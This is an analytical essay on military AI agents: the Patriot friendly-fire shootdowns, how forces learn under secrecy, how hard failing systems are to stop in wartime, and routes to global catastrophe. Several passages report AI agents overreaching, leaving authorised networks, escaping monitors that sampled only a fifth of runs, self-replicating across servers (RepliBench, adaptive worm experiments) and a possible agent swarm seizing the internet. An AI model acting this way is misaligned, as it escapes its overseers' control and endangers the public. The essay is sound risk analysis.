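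According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to fly around a building near the station. Its orders are still unknown. If they covered only the station, the drone exceeded its mandate by hitting the building, but the cause was poor flying rather than a wrongly learned goal.

If the Russians had encrypted the computer, this case might be almost as obscure as the one in Libya. Their own engineers may also have found it hard to investigate, because the drone transmitted nothing and the Ukrainians have its wreckage. The Russians could still have learned about the miss from a reconnaissance drone or from Ukrainian news. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for errors and will correct them.

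### What armed forces learn in private

Armed forces have learned a great deal from accidents without disclosing everything about them. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service uses the board's findings to prevent another crash rather than to punish anyone. A separate board writes a public report.

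The US Navy started its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The programme requires written proof that every part that keeps water out meets its standard, and inspectors check that proof. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, though its submarines are among its most secret equipment.

These systems work well partly because nobody can overlook a crash or a sunken submarine, whereas an agent's overreach may leave no visible damage. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two reported incidents. If samples are chosen at random at that rate, a single bad action has an 80 per cent chance of going unseen, even when the organisation is free to examine all its own records. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research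 and its Applications* (2025) says that people who trust an AI system's output too much can miss its failures, especially in stressful or unfamiliar conditions.

The best-known study of how well a secretive force learns is political scientist Scott Sagan's 1993 book on the safety of American nuclear weapons. According to Purcell's review, *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested the theory that good organisation can prevent serious accidents against the theory that such accidents are rare but inevitable. He examined the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 at Thule in Greenland, then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether the forces had learned.

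Sagan found that these organisations learned, but not enough. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, he says that their members' parochial interests constrain what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. In a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he attributes the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. He later warned in *On the Brink* that accidents are bound to happen and that American nuclear policy too often seems to assume they will not.

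*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reviews a history of American nuclear weapons by the journalist Eric Schlosser. One document Schlosser obtained lists at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Although these incidents were recorded, Blair says that safety engineers and the people who handled the weapons often lacked information they needed to make them less dangerous. Even a complete classified record is of limited use if the people who could act on it are not cleared to read it.

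### When a lesson has to leave the organisation that learned it

Civil aviation once had a similar problem without any military secrecy. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

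The United States then set up a confidential system in which pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and distributes the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify.

United's programme shows that an organisation can learn and still leave others exposed, and the same problem arises between branches of the armed forces. Blair recounts that a highly classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over a radio site that sends launch orders to missile submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force's missile crews received no similar safeguard, because their missiles could have been destroyed if they delayed during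 a surprise attack. The case is good evidence that a service can learn despite secrecy, but weaker evidence that secrecy blocks learning between services, because the Air Force's exemption seems to have been deliberate.

Allies have more reason to share information when one of them is the victim. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. About ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Both governments eventually published some findings about Patriot's failures, but the second shootdown shows that militaries may have only days to share a warning during a war.

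Rivals share the least, though they have occasionally shared safety ideas. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, publicly described coded locks for nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. He could explain the principle without revealing any codes. A similar exchange about AI agents is possible, but most failures in war would be harder to discuss because each side benefits when the other's weapons go wrong. The argument that secrecy can coexist with learning is therefore strong within one service but weaker when lessons must reach other services, allies and rivals.

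### Incident databases, outside evaluators and shared failure types

Public databases of AI incidents contain only what the press has reported or somebody has volunteered, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The AI Incident Database's entry on the Kargu-2, for instance, repeats the UN panel's account, so it adds no independent evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that much of the apparent pattern in its 336 main records reflected how each case had been disclosed. Its records can suggest what to test but cannot show how often agents fail.

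Legal duties to report are patchy. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models report serious incidents, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly every incident it studied appears to fall outside California's 2025 law on frontier AI, though it leaves the exact thresholds to lawyers.

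Armed forces keep accident records, but it is not publicly known whether any of them requires all its units to report AI agents' failures to one classified database. Such a database should include cases in which a safeguard stopped an agent from overreaching, as *Deviant Machines* recommends for reporting in general. It should also record how often each agent was used, since 12 failures in 400 missions are far more alarming than 12 in 100,000. The database would let cleared engineers compare cases across compartments, but a spy who gained access could find every reported weakness. Separate levels of access would reduce that danger, provided the engineers who repair the agents could still read what caused the failures.

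Nuclear weapons plants already have cleared outside evaluators. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent American agency, inspects the plants and publishes safety recommendations. METR and Redwood Research did comparable work for OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, though on a civilian test. Cyber Command's task force will get its technical expertise mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center, which has the clearances but is part of one of the organisations deploying the models. Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. *The Agent Incident Registry*, for example, discloses that its authors' employer sells security products for agents.

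The easiest remedy is to share failure types without operational detail, as the aviation industry has done for decades. A military could warn its allies that an agent with an impossible task had left its authorised network through a software supplier, without naming the mission or the target. The warning would help anyone using a similar model. Sharing would work less well for failures that an enemy can trigger, such as a drone's inability to recognise a tank behind an angled sheet, because the failure type itself must stay secret. Those cases are better suited to the classified database.

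### Following a warning from unit to unit

Auditors with the necessary clearances could measure how much secrecy impedes learning. They could sample faults that one unit had found in software used by several, then record how long each warning took to reach the other units and whether the fault recurred in the meantime. They would compare compartmented programmes with programmes that were classified but more widely shared. If the same faults recurred much more often in the compartmented programmes, that would be strong evidence that secrecy prevents learning. If warnings were equally slow in both, the obstacle would more likely be overwork, poor records or fear for careers.

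That audit would miss faults that nobody had noticed. A force could measure detection by secretly planting the same harmless fault in copies of an agent that several units use in exercises, and counting how many units reported it. It could then repeat the trial with the supplier's engineers allowed to see the logs. If the engineers often found the fault where units had missed it, the force would know how much detection it was losing by keeping them out.

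## Is a failing system harder to stop in wartime?

A unit that learns of a fault in time still has to stop the system. Pessimists expect the unit to hesitate during a war, when the system may be all that protects it. People who trust military command reply that armed forces have grounded aircraft and withdrawn weapons during wars. Stopping a system means deciding to stop it, getting the order through, and undoing what the system has already done.

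War makes a failing system harder to stop and its mistakes harder to undo. A commander who switches off an air defence system during a bombardment may lose the base, whereas he would risk little on a quiet day. It is also harder for him to tell whether the system is failing, because jamming and deception make sound systems behave oddly too. His order may not arrive, because the enemy is jamming the link or the system is keeping silent to avoid detection. An administrator can unblock a hospital's traffic in minutes, but nobody can undo a strike on a foreign server, and the server's owner may retaliate before anyone explains the mistake. Kempkey and colleagues add that leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage may rush into deployments that are hard to reverse.

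### When a commander should withdraw a suspect system

Let *p* be the chance that a system has a fault, *H* the harm it would do if it had one and kept running, and *L* the loss from going without it. The commander should withdraw the system when *p* × *H* is greater than *L*. If *H* is 10 and *L* is 1, he should withdraw it once he thinks a fault is more than 10 per cent likely. If war raises *L* to 6 and *H* stays at 10, he should wait until he thinks a fault is more than 60 per cent likely.

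In the earlier example of the network defenders, one anomaly meant a 72 per cent chance of a wrong goal in peacetime but only a 10 per cent chance under attack. It would therefore justify withdrawal only in peacetime.

Following the rule can be rational for the commander and still bad for other people. Suppose he is 50 per cent sure of a fault during a war. The expected harm from continuing is 5 and the loss from stopping is 6, so he carries on, even if he counts every victim equally. But the system protects his own troops, while the harm may fall on a neutral country's hospitals. If only 2 of the 10 units of harm would fall on his own side and he ignores the rest, he becomes much slower to stop.

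| | Cost of going without the system | He stops if he counts all the harm (10) | He stops if he counts only his own side's harm (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | Above 10% | Above 50% |
| War | 6 | Above 60% | Never |

He can also restrict the system without withdrawing it. If requiring approval for each action means a loss of 1.5 but prevents 80 per cent of the harm, it is worth doing once his suspicion passes about 19 per cent. In Sahoo's scheme, an agent whose control score falls below 0.4 needs explicit permission for each action. Below 0.2, it stops acting autonomously and follows a preset safe routine. A restriction is useful only if the people giving orders understand exactly what it restricts, and in Iraq in 2003 they did not.

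### The two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a target was hardly a concern. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that the Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to trust it too much because of apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

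In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending jet could fit them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew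 relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft nearby. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The battery exceeded its mandate without anyone disobeying orders, because its authority to defend itself against missiles did not extend to a friendly jet.

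The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* recounts that on 24 March another Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired back. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that Central Command called the two incidents "separate and distinct" but was considering changes to procedure.

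After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American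 Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

The standby order reached every battery, but it failed because it left automatic firing switched on behind a single barrier. An officer could remove that barrier without realising that he was also giving permission to fire.

Central Command described the error differently. Its investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. If he is right, a rule against automatic firing would probably have saved White, but a better way of identifying friendly aircraft might not have.

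After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of combat. There were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at, which he attributes to luck.

### What the inquiries recommended

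The British board wanted research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail and closer coordination between flight planners and those who ran operations. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its transponder checked after take-off and the cockpit should show a warning for every kind of failure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended repairing the encrypted identification system, which had already performed poorly in training exercises. It also wanted air defences to share a better picture of the sky, and crews to have more control over what a battery did. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. American batteries fired on only 11 occasions, and two of those engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. A commander who tracked only the rate of shootdowns per flight,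 roughly one in 20,000, would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own board objected to giving a system as lethal as Patriot to "crews trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training had not covered this. The board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

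The Patriot case partly supports both sides. Commanders reacted to the first deaths with a partial measure that failed, as pessimists would predict when a weapon seems indispensable. But they withdrew the system's authority to fire during the war, less than two weeks after the first error became known. It probably helped that the headquarters in charge of air defence was also responsible for the aircraft in danger. Civilians at risk from a drone that misclassifies targets have no headquarters responsible for both them and the drone.

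### Copies on other people's machines

The Patriot batteries belonged to the force that wanted to stop them, but a cyber agent that has copied itself into foreign networks runs on computers its owner does not control and may not be able to list. If the copies have lost contact and cannot receive a recall order, somebody has to remove them machine by machine. An enemy's administrators would not trust a removal tool from the attacker. A neutral company might trust one, but the attacker would first have to admit to the operation.

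WannaCry, a ransomware worm that the American and British governments later blamed on North Korea, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It was unusually easy to stop. Before encrypting a computer's files, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and it exited if the attempt succeeded. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the domain, and the worm largely stopped spreading. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he rejected the theory that the worm's makers had meant the check as an emergency switch. He thought it was a clumsy way to avoid analysis, since some researchers' test systems answer every such request, which would make the worm exit.

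Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers often register domains that malware contacts to count infections, so somebody was bound to register this one. It was lucky that registering it also stopped the malware, though this could not decrypt files or protect a computer that had no route to the internet. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced a new sample that used a different domain, which the company had to register separately. Computers were contacting that domain about once a second.

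Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, had no such switch. A working group of companies and researchers joined the bodies that manage internet domain names in blocking the domains from which the worm's latest version could fetch updates. This cut the copies off from their makers but left them on the machines. The Conficker Working Group (2010) considered its biggest failure to be not cleaning infected computers, millions of which still carried the early versions. Six years after defenders took over the worm's domains, nearly a million machines remained infected, although its makers had all but abandoned it.

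*Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a study of that clean-up in different countries, found that it seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP. National centres set up to fight such infections had no visible effect. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller was too small a threat to justify the work. The withdrawal rule applies here too, because the provider pays for the clean-up while other people bear much of the remaining risk.

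Every new copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web domain before acting, so one person could stop most copies at once. To stop Conficker completely, the owner of each infected machine had to act. A military agent that needs its owner's server would be closer to WannaCry. One that carries its own model and works offline would be closer to Conficker, but potentially worse, because a leftover copy could keep choosing targets without new instructions. If owners cleaned or replaced 3 per cent of the machines still infected each month, about 16 per cent would remain infected after five years, even if the agent never spread again. Removing the agent would not restore what it had destroyed, as NotPetya's victims found when they had to replace their computers.

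### Weapons that forces withdrew in wartime

Other cases support the claim that armed forces will stop using a faulty weapon during a war. In November 2007, an American F-15 broke apart on a training flight over Missouri. The US Air Force stopped nearly all F-15 flights, including those by F-15Es supporting troops in Afghanistan. It inspected the F-15Es before returning them to service about two weeks later. Other aircraft did much of their work in the meantime.

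In the Second World War, American submarines carried torpedoes with a magnetic exploder that was supposed to go off beneath a ship's hull but often went off early or not at all. Captains complained for more than a year before Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet's submarines to disable it in June 1943. They could still use the torpedo's contact exploder, which also turned out to be faulty. Submarines under a separate command in Australia kept using the magnetic exploder for months after the order.

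Both forces lost little by stopping because they had something else to use. One had a different aircraft to replace the F-15E, and the other had an older mechanism in the same torpedo. Patriot crews could use semi-automatic mode against aircraft or leave the job to fighters, but they had no substitute against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to approve every step.

How hard it is to stop a failing agent in wartime therefore depends largely on decisions made before the war. A defence ministry can switch off its AI agent at the first serious doubt if it has kept a trained team able to run its network by hand, but without that team it may have to leave a suspect agent running. The team also needs practice at running the network, because, as Hawley warns, operators who only watch an automated system lose their skills. A second agent is a poor substitute for the team if it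 uses the same model as the first, because it may have the same fault.

The pessimists are therefore probably right that a failing system is harder to stop in wartime when it has no substitute, or when copies of it are beyond their owner's reach. Their claim is much weaker when forces have other ways to do the weapon's job. These few cases cannot show how often forces hesitate to stop using a failing weapon, because weapons that commanders suspected were faulty but kept using rarely become famous.

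### Measuring the delay

Armed forces could examine their own records for every fielded system that drew a serious safety warning, and measure the time from the warning to the first restriction and to full withdrawal. They could then compare delays in wartime and peacetime, and for systems with and without a substitute. If wartime delays were long only where there was no substitute, keeping a fallback would solve much of the problem. If they were long whether or not there was a substitute, the cause would more likely be poor evidence or commanders' reluctance to admit a fault.

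An exercise could separate those two causes. Officers defending a simulated network would receive the same evidence that their agent was faulty, but only half would have a trained human team ready to take over. The organisers would record how strong the evidence had to be before each officer stopped the agent, and whether learning of harm to a neutral hospital changed the officer's decision. They would then send the stop order to copies of the agent on machines the officers did not control, some with no working connection, and count how many were still running a week later.

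## Could a state's autonomous agents cause a global catastrophe?

A program that nobody can fully remove may still do little harm. Leftover copies of the Conficker worm stayed on computers for years, but the internet kept working. To cause a global catastrophe, a state's agents would have to do far more damage than any cyberattack so far, either directly or by starting a war.

### A threshold for global catastrophe

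Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population across a wide area but humanity can recover, and existential if humanity could never recover. The word "affects" makes the catastrophic threshold hard to apply. One of their examples is the 1918 flu, which they say killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive, so the pandemic qualifies only if people who fell ill and recovered also count. But if non-fatal effects count, an outage that stopped a billion people from using a payment app for an afternoon might also qualify.

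A stricter threshold counts people only if the event kills them or deprives them of food, clean water, electricity or medical care for at least three months. An event is a global catastrophe if it does this to a tenth of the world's population, or about 830 million people, slightly more than the combined population of the United States and the European Union. The three-month minimum is arbitrary, but it excludes blackouts that engineers repair within days.

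*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts them by who intended the killing, which could be nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI system. It includes a story for each category to answer people who ask how AI could do this, but it gives no probabilities. The stories help identify the steps a catastrophe would require, but they are not evidence that those steps will happen.

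Every step on a route has to occur, so the chance of the whole route is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. For example, five steps at 40 per cent each give a total of about 1 per cent. An analyst who judged each step separately would get a total that was too low, because a government reckless enough to release an agent that copies itself is also more likely to have neglected its recall system.

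### Automated escalation to nuclear war

Five things would have to happen for automated forces to start a catastrophic nuclear war.

1. Nuclear-armed rivals, or countries they protect, let their systems retaliate without a person's approval.
2. A clash between those systems grows faster than people can stop it.
3. The fighting threatens nuclear forces, or the networks that warn of a nuclear attack.
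4. One side launches a nuclear weapon.
5. The exchange that follows is large enough to pass the threshold.

Some evidence supports the first step. Air defences can already fire automatically, and American doctrine accepts that fast wars may need fully autonomous systems. But no state has said that it lets drones or cyber agents retaliate against a nuclear-armed rival on their own.

Critch and Tsimerman suggest why a government might allow this. In their story about states, leaders negotiating with a rival show toughness by tightening the "red lines" coded into their drone fleets. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones counterattack too strongly and cross a deeper line. Reversing the escalation is difficult in practice and makes leaders look weak at home. The conflict becomes a global war, and the machines can keep fighting even as the people they serve die out. The part about red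 lines is plausible, since some players in RAND's war game also used autonomy to signal resolve. Critch and Tsimerman do not specify which weapons kill almost everyone, but nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate.

A smaller war could also draw in the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues model this risk by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that their involvement escalates, and that attempts to calm the crisis fail. They attribute the fact that no proxy war led to a great-power war during the Cold War to crisis management, which sometimes barely worked. It relied on direct communication and on leaders having hours to decide, and AI could shorten the time leaders have.

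Their model also shows why it would matter if governments became slightly worse at managing crises. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments calm 95 per cent of such crises, and that faster weapons reduce this to 90 per cent. The share that ends in war then doubles, from 5 to 10 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues accept that AI might instead help governments manage crises.

The evidence is strongest for the last step, because the weapons exist. Some climate scientists estimate that smoke from a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that killed billions of people. Others dispute their assumptions about the smoke, but even if the estimates were several times too high, more than 830 million people would die.

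The weakest step in this route is from automated fighting to a nuclear launch, because people still decide whether to launch, and nobody has tested whether damage from the fighting would lead them to do it. Even so, this is the most credible of the four routes, because it does not require machines to acquire a new way to kill hundreds of millions of people.

### A spreading agent that disables essential infrastructure

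An agent could in principle cause a global catastrophe without a war. A state would first have to release a self-copying agent, which would have to spread through many kinds of computer beyond its target. It would then have to get from office networks into the industrial controls that run power, water or fuel supplies, and disable them. Finally, the services would have to stay down for months in many countries.

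The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe an agent that copies itself onto different kinds of device, so at least one state wants such a tool. The best evidence that such an agent could spread comes from Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm around an open-weight language model (one that anybody can download) small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). When the worm took over a computer with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices then used that model to reason.

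Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. On average it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. They say it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified on average.

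The result is weaker evidence about the real internet. The researchers had put common vulnerabilities on every machine and did not try to make the worm stealthy. The worm was also slow. Its longest line of copies averaged about five generations in a week, whereas Code Red, which followed fixed instructions, spread widely within hours. A state would probably build something faster, but a worm that has to reason about each target gives defenders more time.

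There is also some evidence that an agent could attack industrial controls. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models started with access to a simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. An agent with that success rate could compromise many plants if it attacked hundreds and its failures did not alert the others. AISI cautions that such results do not show how models would perform against defended company networks.

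An agent that did get in would do damage only if it had been instructed to destroy whatever it reached, as NotPetya was programmed to do, or had learned to treat destruction as a way to finish its task. An agent that cut off a region's electricity would also hinder itself, because many of the computers it was running on would eventually lose power.

### NotPetya and the case against

The record so far gives good reason to doubt that this route would reach the threshold. NotPetya was one of the most destructive cyberattacks ever, and the usual high estimate of its damage is about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the world's 2017 output of about $81 trillion. It would have taken about 800 attacks of that size to cost a tenth of that output. Money is an imperfect measure, because patients can die when a hospital loses power even if the financial cost is small, but the gap is still enormous.

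Part of the reason is that power companies use different equipment, software and network layouts, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. The 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid took years to prepare and cut off power to part of one city for little more than an hour. People can often run equipment by hand when they cannot trust its computers. Defenders can also use AI, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

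Pessimists reply that these differences protect us mainly from fixed programs. NotPetya carried a set list of ways to break in and could not devise another if they all failed. An agent can study each system and write a new attack for it, which could reduce months of preparation to hours. Patching might also come too late. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months, but many organisations had not installed it. Guan and colleagues' worm used published warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended.

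This is a strong reply about how far an agent could spread. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the worm experiment, points out that defenders can still block the worm's paths by dividing networks into sections, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and installing patches. Defenders can take these measures without knowing in advance which attack the agent will write.

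The reply is much weaker on how long the damage would last. An agent that adapts to every network still cannot prevent an engineer from closing a circuit breaker by hand. To keep the power off for three months, it would have to break equipment that is hard to replace. Large transformers are the main worry, because a new one can take more than a year to arrive. A coordinated attack that destroyed many of them could be a disaster for several countries, but the claim that an agent could do this to enough grids to affect 830 million people has the least evidence of any step in the argument.

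### An agent that survives outside its owner's control

An agent that outlived its owner's control could do harm over a longer period. These steps would all have to happen.

1. A copy keeps running after its owner has lost contact with it or tried to recall it.
2. It finds computers powerful enough to run its model.
3. It copies itself onto them and survives attempts to remove it.
4. It gains money, access or human helpers faster than defenders can take them away.
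5. It uses these resources to cause a catastrophe.

Ordinary malware has already done the first of these, as Conficker's leftover copies show. For the next two, AISI uses RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

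AISI's tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot self-replicate without help, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could do so from start to finish.

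Newer experiments test the whole process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy running. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, the files that contain a trained model, so they copied Qwen, an open-weight model. The Qwen model in the table copied itself.

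| Model | Release | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

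Almost all of Claude's improvement was in producing working copies. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 and produced 29. In 2025, AISI had found models weak at installing copies, among other stages.

In another test, Air and colleagues started Qwen on a server in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with two other Qwen models, where the agent also had to launch the next attack, only about 6 per cent of runs produced a working copy.

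These experiments made the agent's task easier. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a break-in would expose them, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues say the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding suitable servers, because few servers on the internet have GPUs powerful enough to run the model. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy that tried four suitable servers would make an average of 1.3 new copies, which is enough for the population to grow. The supply of servers may therefore limit growth more than the agent's skill does.

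Defenders are also likely to notice some of this activity, because one of the Qwen models takes up about 119 gigabytes and running it puts a heavy load on expensive hardware. But each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

An agent also has to try to copy itself. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. That is reassuring about agents that nobody has told to spread, but much less so about a system like ECHOTRIBBLE, whose designers want it to make copies.

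### Amodei's warning about a swarm

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control.

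Amodei was writing about AI companies' agents, but a state's agents could have the same faults. He described what a swarm might become able to do between March and September 2027, and did not predict that one would do it.

Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Damage of $500 billion would be about 50 times NotPetya's, but only about 0.4 per cent of current annual world output. Such an attack would be by far the worst cyberattack in history, but it would not necessarily leave 830 million people short of food, water, power or medical care. Amodei added that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards, so his first figure is not an upper limit.

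Amodei's warning deserves some weight, because he can see unreleased models and their test results. But published tests do not yet show an agent taking over large numbers of defended computers, let alone most of the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings from the industry as hype. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace the development of advanced AI, but he did not endorse Amodei's timetable in the statement that Tom's Guide quotes.

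A botnet could overload websites, steal money and rent out computing power, but its owner would still need a way to turn those resources into mass harm. Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI system that intends to kill skips this problem. An AI system at a social media company bribes a frightened employee of another company to hand over a more powerful system, then asks that system to take over the internet. The more powerful system does so, and also takes over many of the world's robots, but the story doesn't explain how.

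An agent could realistically bribe people to help it. But going from survival to enough power to cause a catastrophe is the least plausible step on this route. A surviving agent would probably have to attack infrastructure, provoke a war or obtain a biological weapon, and each of those has its own obstacles.

### Automated forces that stop obeying their government

In the fourth route, a government loses control of its own armed forces because their software fails or someone else takes command of them.

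| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The government relies on automated forces that its people could not defeat | Armies are buying many more drones, but soldiers still do most military work |
| Most of the force stops obeying at once | Copies of the same software can share a fault, but no army has lost control this way |
| Recall and shutdown both fail | Jamming and hidden copies can block a recall, though usually for only part of a force |
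| The machines keep themselves fuelled, armed and repaired | No present force can do this |
| They do enough harm to pass the threshold | Only nuclear and perhaps biological weapons could do this quickly |

Governments are moving towards wider military use of AI agents. The Pentagon launched an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, and one of its seven main projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, according to Help Net Security. But this is a long way from an army that could function without people.

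The best protection today is that autonomous weapons depend on people for supplies. A drone that ignores its orders lands or crashes when its battery runs out, and a missile launcher can't fire again until somebody reloads it. If a fault affected 10 million single-use drones, they would have to kill an average of 83 people each to cause 830 million deaths. Drones that ignore orders could still massacre many people or start a war, but they could not sustain a global campaign by themselves.

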